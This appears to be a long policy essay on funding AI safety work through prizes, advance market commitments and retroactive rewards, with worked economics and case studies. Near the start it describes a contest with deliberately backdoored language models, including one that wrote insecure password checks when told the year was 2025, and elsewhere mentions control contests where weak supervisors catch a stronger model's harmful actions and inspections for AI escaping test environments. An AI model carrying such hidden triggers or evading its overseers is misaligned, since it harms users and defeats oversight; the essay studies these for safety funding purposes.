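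Even the warm-up trigger was broader than Jane Street intended, and often fired when people merely mentioned pi. Entrants also found odd behaviour that the organisers had not planted. When the same entrant asked the first model to write a login check, the code used scrambled passwords, which is the safer practice. When he told the model in its background instructions that the year was 2025, it repeatedly wrote code that compared plain passwords instead. For 2026 it went back to scrambled ones. This didn't count because it had nothing to do with the official trigger, but someone auditing a model for a bank would want to know about it, perhaps more than about the Game of Life.

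The criterion was therefore clear but narrower than the purpose of the research. It also didn't prevent disagreement. Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three models, but according to Jane Street, nobody did.

"Solving alignment" is the hardest goal to specify. Delaney doubts that anyone could write a detailed technical standard for it, or even for a small part of it. He considers a prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, that would be paid only if a varied panel of safety researchers agreed with high certainty that someone had solved the problem. The panel could reject a trick that would technically satisfy a written rule. But entrants would have a reason to study the panel's tastes, and they couldn't work out their chance of being paid. Delaney also expects progress to come through many small improvements, which a single prize at the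 end would reward poorly.

AI control, Redwood Research's speciality, is somewhere between hardware and alignment. Delaney imagines a contest to build a supervisor from a weak model. The supervisor would have to catch a stronger model's harmful actions at a minimum success rate, within a limit on computing. Organisers could score entries automatically, but a team might tune its supervisor to the behaviour of the one misbehaving model in the contest. ARC Prize (2025), a contest in AI reasoning, deals with a similar problem by calculating the final scores once, after entries close, on a private set of tasks. A control contest could do the same with misbehaving models that no entrant had seen, although the winner might still fail against a model that misbehaved in a new way.

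The research group Rethink Priorities looked into a very large alignment prize in 2022. It noted that successful prizes have often been for engineering problems with a clear "victory state". It proposed offering money for a question only if nearly all alignment researchers accept it, the people meant to answer it mostly like it, and someone very sceptical of such prizes has tried to find its flaws. These tests are sensible, but a question that nearly all alignment researchers accept is probably one that existing funders already support.

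One prize idea that Rethink Priorities cites is to reverse-engineer "100%" of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition model, but it is unclear what "100%" would require. A team might describe the job of every neuron and still be unable to predict what the network will do with a strange image. Judges would need a way to check that the team can explain the network's behaviour as well as describe its parts, for instance by asking the team to predict the effects of changes to the network. Supporters of prizes propose spending a few million dollars on working out such details before committing billions, which seems cheap.

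### Repeated work and entrants without money

Prizes give teams a reason to keep their findings secret. If five teams need the same testing tool, which costs $300,000 to build, and don't share it, they will spend $1.5 million between them. They may also repeat each other's failures. Some repetition is useful, because a second team may succeed where the first gave up, but building the same tool five times is wasteful.

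Delaney's remedy is to pay smaller prizes along the way for partial results, or even for promising failures, on condition that the team shares what it learned. ARC Prize makes teams publish their solutions before they get an official score. In 2026 it added a prize partway through the contest, and *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes how the winning entries work. The runner-up had built on the organisers' template. But an early prize has to be large enough to make up for the lead its winner gives away, or the best team will skip it.

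Early prizes also give teams money before the competition ends. In XPRIZE's current competition to desalinate seawater, teams reach the final and win $2 million by producing 100,000 litres a day for a month. The finalists must then run a plant ten times the size for a year. But even the semi-final requires a working plant, so the $2 million helps only teams that have already raised a lot of money elsewhere.

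Safety researchers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Jane Street's three models had 671 billion parameters each, far too many for a personal computer, as *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* complains. Jane Street gave entrants online access to the models and some of their internal workings, so people without a data centre could take part. Entrants who wanted to run or alter the models themselves needed much more money.

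Paying part of the cost in advance can help a poor team far more than raising the prize. Take the cautious team with $5 million in the bank, which would need a reward of about $35.6 million before it risked $2 million on a 20% chance. If the funder gives the team $1 million towards the work, the condition becomes

0.8 × ln(4) + 0.2 × ln(4 + *R*) ≥ ln(5)

and the necessary reward falls to about $8.2 million. On average the funder pays $2.6 million, made up of the $1 million grant and a one in five chance of paying $8.2 million. The prize alone would have cost it $7.1 million on average. For the team with only $3 million, the reward falls from around $240 million to $13 million.

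The mixture still discourages teams that doubt themselves. A team that privately thinks it has a 5% chance would have to spend $1 million of its own for an average return of $410,000. But the funder has to choose who gets the grants, so it needs the expert judgement that a prize was meant to make unnecessary. It could reduce this problem by giving many teams grants for a cheap first stage and paying for the expensive stage only if the early results are good.

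### What AI safety contests have produced

Most prizes in AI safety have been small, and organisers have published little about whether they worked. The table lists the main contests discussed here.

| Contest | Money offered or awarded | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, fourth round, 2018 | $20,000 awarded | 10 | Four prizes; the organisers ended the contest |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | $225,000 | No reliable figure | Six winning entries planned |
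| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 | No reliable figure | Eight prizes for tests of AI safety |
| Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel puzzle, 2026 | $50,000 | No reliable figure | Three people solved one of the three main models |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026 | Over $150,000 | No reliable figure | Second-phase entries under way in late October |
| ISPA Inspection Prize | $5m–$20m | Open, with no deadline | No published winner |

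The AI Alignment Prize has the most revealing record because its organisers and entrants discussed its failings in public. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it for about a year with money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the last round, two entries won $7,500 each. One was a method for discouraging an AI from having large side effects, and the other was a series of essays about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Two other entries won $2,500 each. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev said that the contest had stimulated a lot of good work, but that fewer people entered each round and it wasn't worth continuing in that form.

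One of the organisers said that nobody would do good safety research just for a chance at $5,000. He thought a prize ten times larger would mostly attract bad entries and that prestige would work better, but he didn't know how to provide it. A reader objected that entries should stop falling on their own, because each remaining entrant has a better chance of winning. That holds only if people care mainly about the money. If they enter for the prestige of beating a strong field, a smaller field makes the contest less attractive, and entries can keep falling.

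Other readers thought a year was too short. People need to believe a prize will still exist in six months before they start on an idea that takes that long to develop, and the organisers had not promised that it would.

Some entrants described whether the contest had changed what they did. One said that the prize had prompted an essay setting out a research agenda, which would otherwise have appeared much later or not at all. Another considered doing extra work for the money but didn't. A winner from an earlier round had developed his idea in his spare time, first for an application to a research centre and then for a university project. Several people said they had stopped entering because the winners were mostly established researchers who would have done the work anyway. One reader checked all 16 awards and found no winner who worked full-time on something other than alignment, except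 those whose other support had left them free to concentrate on it. The winner who had worked in his spare time disputed this, but he too had reasons other than the prize to do the work.

These comments are a small, self-selected sample, but they are better evidence than the number of good entries, since people might have written those anyway. Mowshowitz promised that within a month he would publish the lessons he had drawn, but readers were still asking for them long afterwards.

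Later contests offered larger prizes, though the Alignment Prize's organiser had doubted that more money would help. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition rewarded new tests for measuring AI risks, with three first prizes of $50,000 and five smaller ones. One winner was AgentDojo, a useful test of whether an AI agent resists attacks while still doing its job. *AgentDojo wins the Center for AI Safety SafeBench competition* (2025) mentions that AgentDojo's creators had already presented it in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers have career reasons to publish there whether or not anyone offers a prize. Rethink Priorities reports that people were much more willing to enter the center's earlier contests when the topic belonged to mainstream research. A prize on a familiar topic will therefore attract more entries, including more work that would have happened without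 the prize.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran its AI Worldviews Contest to find new arguments that might change its views about when powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It also hoped to make use of essays that people had begun for a much larger contest. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead said in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the larger contest would probably never pay out. To show that its own contest achieved its main purpose, Open Philanthropy would need to name a grant or forecast that changed because of an entry.

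The White-Box Estimation Challenge, run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a better example of a technical goal that computers can score. *Predicting a network without running* explains that entrants get a network with 32 layers of 256 neurons and random weights, and must estimate the average output of each final neuron over random inputs. The computing limit is much too low to get the answer by running the network on enough inputs, so a good entry must use mathematics to work from the weights. A similar method for real models might reveal rare failures that ordinary testing would miss, although success on random networks does not guarantee this.

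Part of the prize money depends on an entry's score, and judges award another part for the ideas behind it. This split is a sensible answer to the specification problem, because a team that wins by exploiting a quirk of the test won't necessarily impress the judges, and an elegant method can win something without the best score. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) warns that judges may skip a submission if they notice dubious claims stated too confidently. Entrants also post write-ups on a public forum, and at least one described what hadn't worked, which may help later teams avoid the same failures.

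The Survival and Flourishing Fund's inspection prize is by far the largest. It pays for organising an inspection of one leading AI company, with help from another, to look for dangers that exist before a model's release, such as an AI escaping from its test environment. Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million. According to Manifund, he will add $1 for every $2 that other funders give, up to $5 million more, so the prize reaches $20 million if they give $10 million.

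*公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026) explains that an inspection needs three organisations. An independent, non-governmental auditor starts and leads the work. A rival AI company acts as its contractor and supplies experts, computing and AI models. The inspected company agrees to let them in. The prize money is for non-governmental organisations that get such inspections going, and it could make a large difference to a small auditor. It is unlikely to persuade an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which would have to agree for other reasons, such as fear of what might escape from a competitor.

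If a prize required only "an inspection", a company could let inspectors in but keep them away from everything important, so the rules must specify what access they get. OpenAI's programme for outside assessors, announced in November 2026, shows how such access can be limited. Staff from four organisations are to examine the company's safety work from the inside. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. One assessor, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

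The fund addresses two common problems with prizes. Organisers can ask in advance whether an inspection would qualify, and the fund will consider grants towards inspections that haven't happened yet. A small auditor therefore doesn't have to pay for everything itself and then hope the judges approve.

### Whether prizes attract more work than they pay for

Supporters often say that a prize attracts far more effort than its purse could buy. This can happen, but only when entrants want something besides the money. Suppose *n* identical teams each spend *C*, the prize is *R*, and there is a chance *P* that somebody wins it. Each team's own chance of winning is *P* / *n*, so the break-even condition becomes

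(*P* / *n*) × *R* ≥ *C*

which means that *n* × *C* ≤ *P* × *R*. The teams' total spending can't exceed the prize multiplied by the chance that somebody wins. Three teams that each have a 20% chance of success, for example, would spend $6 million between them in pursuit of a $12.3 million prize. If they spend more than the whole purse, they must be too optimistic, or they want fame, customers, jobs or the pleasure of solving the problem.

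Entrants can have strong motives other than the prize money. After a different puzzle, Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* told readers that anyone who could solve it had a decent chance of fitting in at the firm. For some entrants, a possible job there may be worth much more than a share of $50,000. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its seven Millennium Problems, and Grigori Perelman, the only winner so far, turned the money down.

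Rethink Priorities used the Millennium Problems to estimate how much research a large alignment prize might buy. It started with someone else's guess that people had spent a million hours on one of the problems, and multiplied it by seven to get seven million hours over about 20 years. Its middle estimate was that an alignment prize would attract a fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours. At that rate, a $100 million prize would cost about $570 per hour of research. A full-time researcher at $200,000 a year costs about $100 an hour, so spending the money on salaries would buy nearly six times as much research time. If the prize attracted ten times as many hours, which Rethink Priorities considered a 5% possibility, it would cost $57 an hour.

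Rethink Priorities' investigation took about 16 hours, and its author, who had no experience with prizes, asked readers to treat it as very preliminary. It is still useful for understanding the drawbacks of large prizes. The funder of a $100 million prize keeps the money if nobody wins, but Rethink Priorities warned that an unclaimed prize could damage the field's reputation. It also found that prestige depends only weakly on the size of a cash prize, and doubted that $1 billion would attract many more entries than $100 million. These findings favour several medium-sized prizes for different kinds of researcher over one very large prize.

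Past prizes give some reason for optimism. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) lists the Orteig Prize, worth about $440,000 in 2022 money, which Charles Lindbergh won by flying from New York to Paris. It also lists the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles with a prize of about $3.1 million, which a Stanford team won in 2005. Delaney cites DARPA's vehicle races as an example of prizes bringing varied talent into a field. It was easy to check whether a plane had crossed the ocean or a vehicle had won the race, and in both cases success promised fame and possibly a new industry.

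But we can't tell from the list how often prizes work. AI Impacts spent 10 to 12 hours looking for examples and calls the result incomplete, and a quick search will mostly find famous prizes. Even so, many of the prizes on the list had no winner. Of the six XPRIZEs, one had been won and five were still running, and six of the seven Millennium Problems remained open.

Even an accurate figure for what teams spent would not measure a prize's value. Suppose ten teams spend $2 million each pursuing a $10 million prize, so the organiser can truthfully say that it attracted twice its purse. If $12 million of that went on repeating one another's work, and half of the work funded by the remaining $8 million would have happened anyway, the prize added $4 million of research. That research might still be worth more than $10 million if it includes the winning result.

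Organisers spend money too. One entrant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, reports that Jane Street apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time to prepare its puzzle. At $2.50 an hour, that would have cost as much as the prize. Rethink Priorities allowed that running a $1 million contest could cost ten times the prize.

In AI safety, it also matters who pays for the losing teams' work. A car company that enters a race for driverless vehicles brings new money to the field, but a safety nonprofit that spends six months on a prize uses money from donors, who are often the same people who would fund the prize. Its researchers also set aside other work that may have been more important. Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to people outside the leading AI companies, because cash matters more to them, but most of the experienced people in that group already live on grants.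 A prize is much more likely to add to the total work on AI safety if it attracts chip designers, security engineers or mathematicians who have never worked on the subject. Organisers could check whether it did by asking every entrant, including the losers, what they would have done otherwise and who paid for their time.

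## Advance market commitments and the panels that judge them

An advance market commitment (AMC) pays for each copy of a product that buyers take, up to a limit set beforehand. It suits a funder who wants thousands of copies in daily use better than an inducement prize, which usually pays once and is more useful for getting a discovery made. Economists proposed AMCs for vaccines against diseases of poor countries, where customers had little money and a company that developed a vaccine could expect hard bargaining over its price.

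The bargaining is a problem even when the vaccine is well worth having. Suppose a company must spend $500 million on research and a factory to supply 100 million doses. Each dose costs $2 to make and is worth $20 to the country that receives it. The company needs at least $7 a dose to get its money back. But once the factory exists the $500 million is gone, so the company would rather sell at $3 than not sell at all, and the buyer knows this. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model the price as a bargain in which the company gets a share β of the gain from each sale. In simplified form, if a dose is worth *v* and costs *c* to make, and the company sells *q* doses after investing *I*, it goes ahead only if

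β × (*v* − *c*) × *q* ≥ *I*

If β is one sixth, the company collects $3 a dose above production costs, or $300 million in total, so it never develops the vaccine, even though the vaccine would have been worth $1.3 billion more than everything spent on it. This can happen even if the buyer isn't greedy, since an aid agency that pays $7 when $3 would be enough has less money for other medicines.

### What donors and companies promise each other

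An advance market commitment (AMC) for a vaccine settles the price before the company invests. Donors set aside a fund and promise to add a fixed sum to the ordinary price of each early dose until the fund runs out. In return, the company accepts a ceiling on its later price, so that countries that adopt the vaccine can still afford it. The terms also include a target quantity and a technical standard. Donors pay only for doses that a country orders, and the country usually contributes a small copayment. Kremer and colleagues call the copayment a sort of "kill switch" for products that meet the standard but that nobody wants.

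Donors can easily design a fund that does not encourage enough supply. Suppose they pay a single supplier a set amount per dose from a fixed fund. The company will eventually collect the whole fund even with a small factory, and a larger one would only let it collect the money sooner. If the unspent money earns interest that stays in the fund, the company loses nothing by waiting. Kremer and colleagues show that such a fund gives a monopolist no reason to build extra capacity. Donors do better to give each company a share of the fund in proportion to the supply it commits to.

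The terms should also depend on how close the product is to completion. For a nearly finished vaccine, the AMC mainly needs to pay for factories, and trial results let donors write a precise standard. For a distant one, it must also pay for research, so the top-up must be larger. Nobody can fully specify a distant product, which makes the copayment more useful as a check. Most of what AI safety donors want is distant.

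### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that the World Health Organization estimated was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries was already on sale. Versions that covered the strains found in poorer countries were in late-stage trials, according to *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), a review of the scheme by Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who had all helped to design it.

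Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries, launched the scheme in 2009. Companies offered ten-year contracts to supply part of a target of 200 million doses a year, at no more than $3.50 a dose. A company that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, could claim a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. Gavi paid this as an extra $3.50 on about a fifth of the company's doses, which brought their price to $7 each. The top-up averaged 75 cents a dose over all 500 million doses in the contract.

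The standard was WHO's target product profile (TPP), which required a vaccine to cover at least 60% of the strains causing invasive disease in the target region, including three named types. It also set rules for doses and packaging. An Independent Assessment Committee decided whether each vaccine qualified, and according to Gavi (2008) only that committee could change the standard once the process had begun. A separate panel of international experts appointed the committee's members, whose expertise ranged from public health to contract law, and reviewed their conflicts of interest.

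In practice the committee had an easy job. The World Health Organization checked each vaccine first, and the committee met between one day and four weeks after the vaccine passed. All four decisions that Gavi lists between 2010 and 2017 were unanimous approvals, and two concerned new packaging for vaccines the committee had already accepted. These decisions show that a panel can apply a clear standard quickly, but none tested how a panel would handle a product that divided its members.

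GSK and Pfizer each committed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year and added more in later rounds. By 2016, annual deliveries exceeded 160 million doses and 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. India, by far the largest eligible country, started using it only in 2017, at first in just five states. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 with a vaccine reportedly priced at $2 a dose, when GSK and Pfizer charged $2.90. Gavi says the three have committed to supply more than 1.65 billion doses through 2029.

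Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccine had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Gavi counts over 215 million children reached by the end of 2019 and forecasts "more than 700,000" deaths prevented by the end of 2020. An earlier outside evaluation, Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), put the deaths averted through 2015 at 230,000 to 290,000, according to Gavi's summary.

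### How much of this the AMC caused

These estimates measure what the vaccine achieved. The AMC's contribution is only the part that would not have happened without it, and Kremer and colleagues admit that they "lack a valid counterfactual". Nobody knows when the vaccines would otherwise have reached poor countries, or at what price.

The evidence that the AMC sped up research is weak. MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), argues that the scheme was flawed from the start because of the disease it targeted. An article in Development Today setting out MSF's case points out that both companies were already well advanced with their vaccines and meant to sell them in rich countries. Gavi's second evaluation of results, finished in 2021, found no evidence that the AMC had accelerated research on vaccines in development.

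There is better evidence that the AMC increased supply. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi supported over a similar period without an AMC. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner, and shortages were less severe. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread only as fast as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer children would have received it, and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. Donors had committed about $1.24 billion of the fund by then. On this comparison, each healthy year cost them roughly $100, or $150 including the extra doses at $3.50 each, which is very good value.

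That calculation is weak because it relies on one other vaccine, rotavirus, which may have spread slowly for reasons of its own. The Boston Consulting Group evaluation also found that the pneumococcal vaccine had three to four times the coverage of two other vaccines at the same stage. But Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* warns against crediting the AMC alone, since other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization also helped. The pilot is decent evidence that an AMC can get factories built for a nearly finished product, but almost no evidence that it can start research.

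Critics also think donors overpaid. The MSF Access Campaign said that the companies received $21 per child with the top-up, and that Pfizer and GSK had already earned $1.2 billion through the AMC. MSF wanted Gavi to save the remaining $262 million for a cheaper manufacturer. A Gavi spokesperson told Healio (2019) that the AMC had made the market for this vaccine one of the healthiest Gavi dealt with.

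Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, but they argue that donors couldn't have known this and that offering too little would have been a far worse mistake than offering too much. If donors could otherwise have bought a year of healthy life for $1,638, the average income per person in Gavi's countries, a $2 price would have been the better offer only if the chance of the companies refusing it was below 1.5%. But this defence depends heavily on what else the money could buy. If a healthy year cost only $150 elsewhere, donors should have offered $2 unless they thought the chance of refusal was above 25%.

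### Frontier's purchases of carbon removal

Frontier applies the idea to less mature technology. It pays for carbon dioxide to be taken out of the atmosphere and stored for more than 1,000 years. Nan Ransohoff, who later made the $370 billion estimate of AI philanthropy, led its launch in 2022. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey committed $925 million, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. In June 2026, Frontier announced another $915 million from buyers including Google and Anthropic, bringing the total to $1.8 billion (*$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*).

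A carbon removal method should have a path to costing under $100 a ton and removing over half a billion tons a year, but meeting the criteria does not guarantee a purchase, according to Frontier's *Apply*. Staff also consider whether the team can deliver, whether the deal would diversify the portfolio and whether buying now would speed up the field. More than 60 technical reviewers help them, according to Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal*. Early-stage teams can get $250,000 to $1.5 million in advance. More mature suppliers sign contracts for $10 million to $50 million, and buyers pay only for tons delivered. For example, Frontier arranged a $31.3 million deal with Planetary, which adds alkaline minerals to seawater (Frontier, 2025).

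By October 2026, Frontier's *Progress* listed contracts for 1.84 million tons at $679 million, or about $370 a ton on average. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, 5% of the total. Deliveries are rising fast, with about 63,800 of those tons arriving since the previous November, but Frontier warns that some of the rest may come late or never. At the average price, the delivered tons are worth about $34 million, so suppliers and their investors carry most of the risk that the technology will fail, as an advance market commitment is meant to ensure.

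| | Pneumococcal vaccine AMC | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fixed at the start | General criteria, with priorities that change as Frontier learns |
| Who decides | An independent committee, after the World Health Organization's checks | Frontier's staff, with advice from outside reviewers |
| Price | One ceiling for all suppliers | A separate price for each contract |
| What a product gains by meeting the standard | The right to compete for supply contracts | Consideration for a purchase |
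| Who wants the product | Governments of poor countries | Companies with climate goals |

Frontier is therefore closer to a foundation that pays on delivery than to the AMC in Kremer and colleagues' model. A company can't calculate what it will earn by meeting the criteria, so it would be unwise to build a plant before it has a contract. In return, Frontier can buy methods nobody had thought of when it launched and stop buying those that disappoint. It plans to spend most of its new money on only 10 to 15 large bets.

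Judgement matters mainly when Frontier picks a supplier. After that, the supplier has an agreed price and doesn't depend on a panel's opinion of its carbon removal. Approved registries issue credits under measurement protocols that Frontier has reviewed with outside scientists.

Frontier says the field has grown from about a dozen companies in 2022 to hundreds, and that more than 350 other companies have together bought almost four million tons. This is encouraging, but Frontier's account doesn't separate its own influence from that of other buyers and new government policies. Early-stage teams still seem to need money in advance. Giving Green's *Frontier Recommendation* described a plan to phase out advance payments, yet Frontier was still offering them in 2026, alongside research grants. Frontier now also wants every deal to have a clear route to lasting demand, such as regulation, because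 the companies behind it can't buy carbon removal for ever.

### What an AMC for AI safety could buy

Nobody appears to have funded an AMC for AI safety. A commenter on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentioned a group that was thinking about one for "AI Safety" credits, but gave no details. If the model is carbon credits, the group will need a standard unit like a ton of carbon dioxide, which is the same whoever removes it, and AI safety has none. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's inspection prize is probably the closest funded scheme, since somebody must decide whether each inspection qualifies, but it doesn't promise to buy a quantity of anything.

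Other proposals are for products a customer could buy: secure computing clusters, interpretability tools, safety audits, and devices that limit data centres to running models. The pneumococcal AMC had buyers who wanted the vaccine but couldn't afford it. AI companies can afford almost anything on this list, so if they aren't buying it, price is probably not the main reason.

Secure computing clusters most closely resemble the vaccine case. Researchers outside the companies need somewhere to study dangerous models without letting them leak or escape, and most have little money. Donors could top up the price researchers pay for each hour of computing, up to a fixed number of hours, and cap the price afterwards. To qualify, a cluster might have to keep out professional attackers during a three-month test. A copayment would show whether researchers prefer the cluster to an ordinary cloud service.

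For interpretability tools, donors might top up the price AI labs pay, until the labs' use reaches a set dollar value. Copayments would weed out tools that engineers find useless. But companies will most readily buy tools that help them fix and sell their models, and those need the least subsidy. The ceiling on later prices also works differently for software, because another copy costs almost nothing to make. Donors could instead require the developer to release the tool free once the fund is spent.

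The copayment may do harm when it is applied to audits. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has reason to prefer a lenient one, so a donor's top-up on each audit sold would reward leniency. It would be better to let somebody who relies on the result, such as an insurer, a regulator or a large customer, choose the auditor, and have donors top up what they pay.

In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney suggests promising to buy a set number of the data-centre devices. Few operators will pay for a device that makes their chips less useful, so a top-up would have to compensate them for the lost use as well as the device, unless a government required them to install it. The government could also buy the devices itself, so that enough exist before such a rule takes effect. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government promised Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine won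 a licence or emergency authorisation. A regulator could judge whether the vaccine qualified, but AI has no regulator with comparable experience of approving products.

Research findings are the worst fit for an AMC, because once a finding is published there are no more copies to sell. A donor who pays for the finding is offering a prize. Donors could keep some of the market test by paying each time a developer adopts the method. They might pay $2 million for every company that uses it on a new model before release, with an outside auditor confirming the use. The company's engineering time would serve as the copayment. But with six large developers, a method could earn at most $12 million, and one that made all six look bad might earn nothing.

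### One commitment in numbers

Take a device that restricts a data centre, and suppose that governments have persuaded eight operators to install 2,500 each. The device costs $20 million to develop, with a 25% chance of success, and $2,000 to make. The operators will pay $2,500. The developer needs $80 million above its production costs to break even, and the operators' extra $500 on each of 20,000 devices provides only $10 million of that. Donors must supply the other $70 million, which is $3,500 per device. In general, the top-up *s* must satisfy

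*s* ≥ *C* / (*p* × *N* × *q*) − *m*

where *C* is the development cost, *p* the chance of success, *N* the number of buyers, *q* the quantity each takes, and *m* what they pay above the production cost.

The number of buyers affects the top-up as much as the chance of success does. If only four operators order, the top-up has to be $7,500. A developer that fears getting so few orders won't start for $3,500. The vaccine scheme could survive India's long absence because dozens of other countries took part. An AMC whose buyers are a handful of AI companies could fail if two or three of them changed their minds.

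Donors can protect the developer by paying more on the early units, as the vaccine scheme did. A $75 million fund that pays $7,500 on each of the first 10,000 devices lets the developer break even with only four customers. But the developer then has little reason to build the capacity to make another 10,000, so the donors should require that capacity before paying the full amount.

Now suppose that a panel decides which devices deserve the top-up, that operators buy only approved devices, and that the developer expects the panel to approve 60% of working ones. The developer's chance of being paid falls from 25% to 15%, so the necessary top-up rises from $3,500 to about $6,170. The donors' average cost rises only from $17.5 million to $18.5 million, because they pay less often. The larger loss is that four in ten working devices never reach a data centre.

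### When a panel replaces the written standard

Donors might accept that loss to pay for things they can't specify. They could promise a top-up for tools that reveal when a model is deceiving its users, and let a panel decide which tools do so. As with a prize, the panel could reject a tool that its developer had merely tuned to the tests and accept one that works in a way nobody foresaw.

The drawback of a panel is that investors have to predict its verdict. A vaccine company could test its product in a laboratory against the World Health Organization's standard. But an investor in a lie detector for AI would need to know what a dozen experts will think in four years, which depends on how much they agree with one another and whether the same people are still on the panel.

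Donors could reduce the guesswork by having the panel publish its reasons for each decision, so that later developers have precedents, and give advance rulings on detailed plans. The panel could also award part of the top-up to a useful but flawed tool, which would reduce the risk for a small company. Frontier may be the best model. It first uses judgement to choose a supplier, then writes a contract with tests that both sides understand. Similarly, a panel could approve a team's plan for a lie detector and agree the test conditions with the team, which would then face only the technical risk. But the panel would have to pick teams in advance, as a grantmaker does, so the scheme would no longer be open to everyone who might succeed.

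Appeals are simple under a written standard, because a second laboratory can repeat the test. If a panel decides by judgement, a developer can complain about the procedure, for example that a judge had a financial interest, but can't easily show that the panel was wrong. Gavi gave its committee a role in settling disputes, but that wouldn't be enough for a dispute about the committee's own verdict. One remedy is to send rejected products to a second panel. If each panel independently approves 60% of working devices, 84% get through, and the top-up needed in the example falls to about $4,260. But a worthless device with a 10% chance of approval by one panel would have a 19% chance of approval by at least one of the two.

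Conflicts of interest would be harder to manage than they were for vaccines. The people best able to judge an interpretability tool often work for a potential buyer, a rival of the seller, or a nonprofit that depends on the donors behind the AMC. Some own shares in AI companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's outside panel, which included past grantees, had a similar problem. Gavi's arrangement, in which one body appoints the judges and checks their interests while another decides on products, would be a good start, and donors should stay out of both bodies.

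A written standard is also open to lobbying. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with nearly finished products may push for a specification that fits their own approach and excludes their rivals'. Giving the decision to a panel moves the lobbying to a later stage, where it may be less visible. One proposal for large AI donors is to reserve 5–10% of such a scheme's budget for people who show how others could game it. That seems worth the money, because a loophole is much cheaper to fix before developers have built products around it.

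Even a perfect panel won't persuade companies to invest if they doubt that the money will be there. The pneumococcal donors paid their money to the World Bank, which held it for the scheme. In Kremer and colleagues' analysis, the basic AMC gives companies no incentive to invest if donors remain free to spend the fund on something else, because the donors can then bargain over the top-up as well as the price. FTX's collapse ended an essay contest that people had written entries for, and *AI safety prizes* recommends a funding vehicle with a very low risk of bankruptcy.

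If donors back a commitment with AI shares, such as Anthropic stock, a fall in the share price could halve the reward after a developer has spent its money. Selling the shares first removes that risk but gives up the growth that makes paying later attractive to these donors. A compromise is to put a fixed sum in trust, invest it in safe assets and return the interest to the donors. Inflation would slowly reduce the fund's real value, which would encourage suppliers to build capacity sooner.

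## Paying for work already done

A donor who can't specify a product, or even a goal, can still promise to reward whatever turns out to have been useful. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed this with Optimism, a company whose network handles Ethereum transactions. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* quotes his reason: "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful."

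A grantmaker who reads a proposal for a new interpretability method has to guess whether it will work. Three years later, a judge can check whether other researchers have replicated the results and whether any AI company uses the method. The judge may still be wrong, but has much more evidence.

A promised reward also lets people act on knowledge they can't prove. Suppose a $50,000 project could earn a $400,000 reward. A grantmaker who gives it a 10% chance of earning the reward expects it to bring in $40,000 on average, which is less than it costs, and turns it down. The researcher has seen an early result that is hard to explain to outsiders, and she puts the chance at 40%. By her estimate the project would bring in $160,000 on average, so she can pay for it herself, or a friend who trusts her can, without convincing the grantmaker.

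A reward can influence a piece of work only if the researcher expects it before she starts. If a fund surprises her with $20,000 for a paper she finished last year, the money had no effect on that paper. It may pay for her next one, and so work like a grant to someone with a good record. It may also persuade other people that good work will earn money later, provided they believe the fund will still exist.

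### Selling part of the reward in advance

An impact certificate lets a team without savings work towards a late reward. If everyone agrees that the same $50,000 project has a 25% chance of winning the $400,000, the whole claim is worth $100,000 on average. The team sells half of it to an investor for $50,000 and does the work. The investor has a 25% chance of collecting $200,000 and otherwise gets nothing, so on average she gets back the $50,000 she paid. Her expected return is therefore zero, even if the reward comes immediately.

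With a delay she loses. If the judges take three years and she could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, her $50,000 would have grown to $66,550, so she needs about two-thirds of the claim. In general, the share *s* that the team sells must satisfy

*s* × *p* × *R* ≥ *C* × (1 + *r*)ᵗ

where *p* is the chance of the reward *R*, *C* is the cost of the work, *r* is the yearly return the investor could get elsewhere and *t* is the wait in years.

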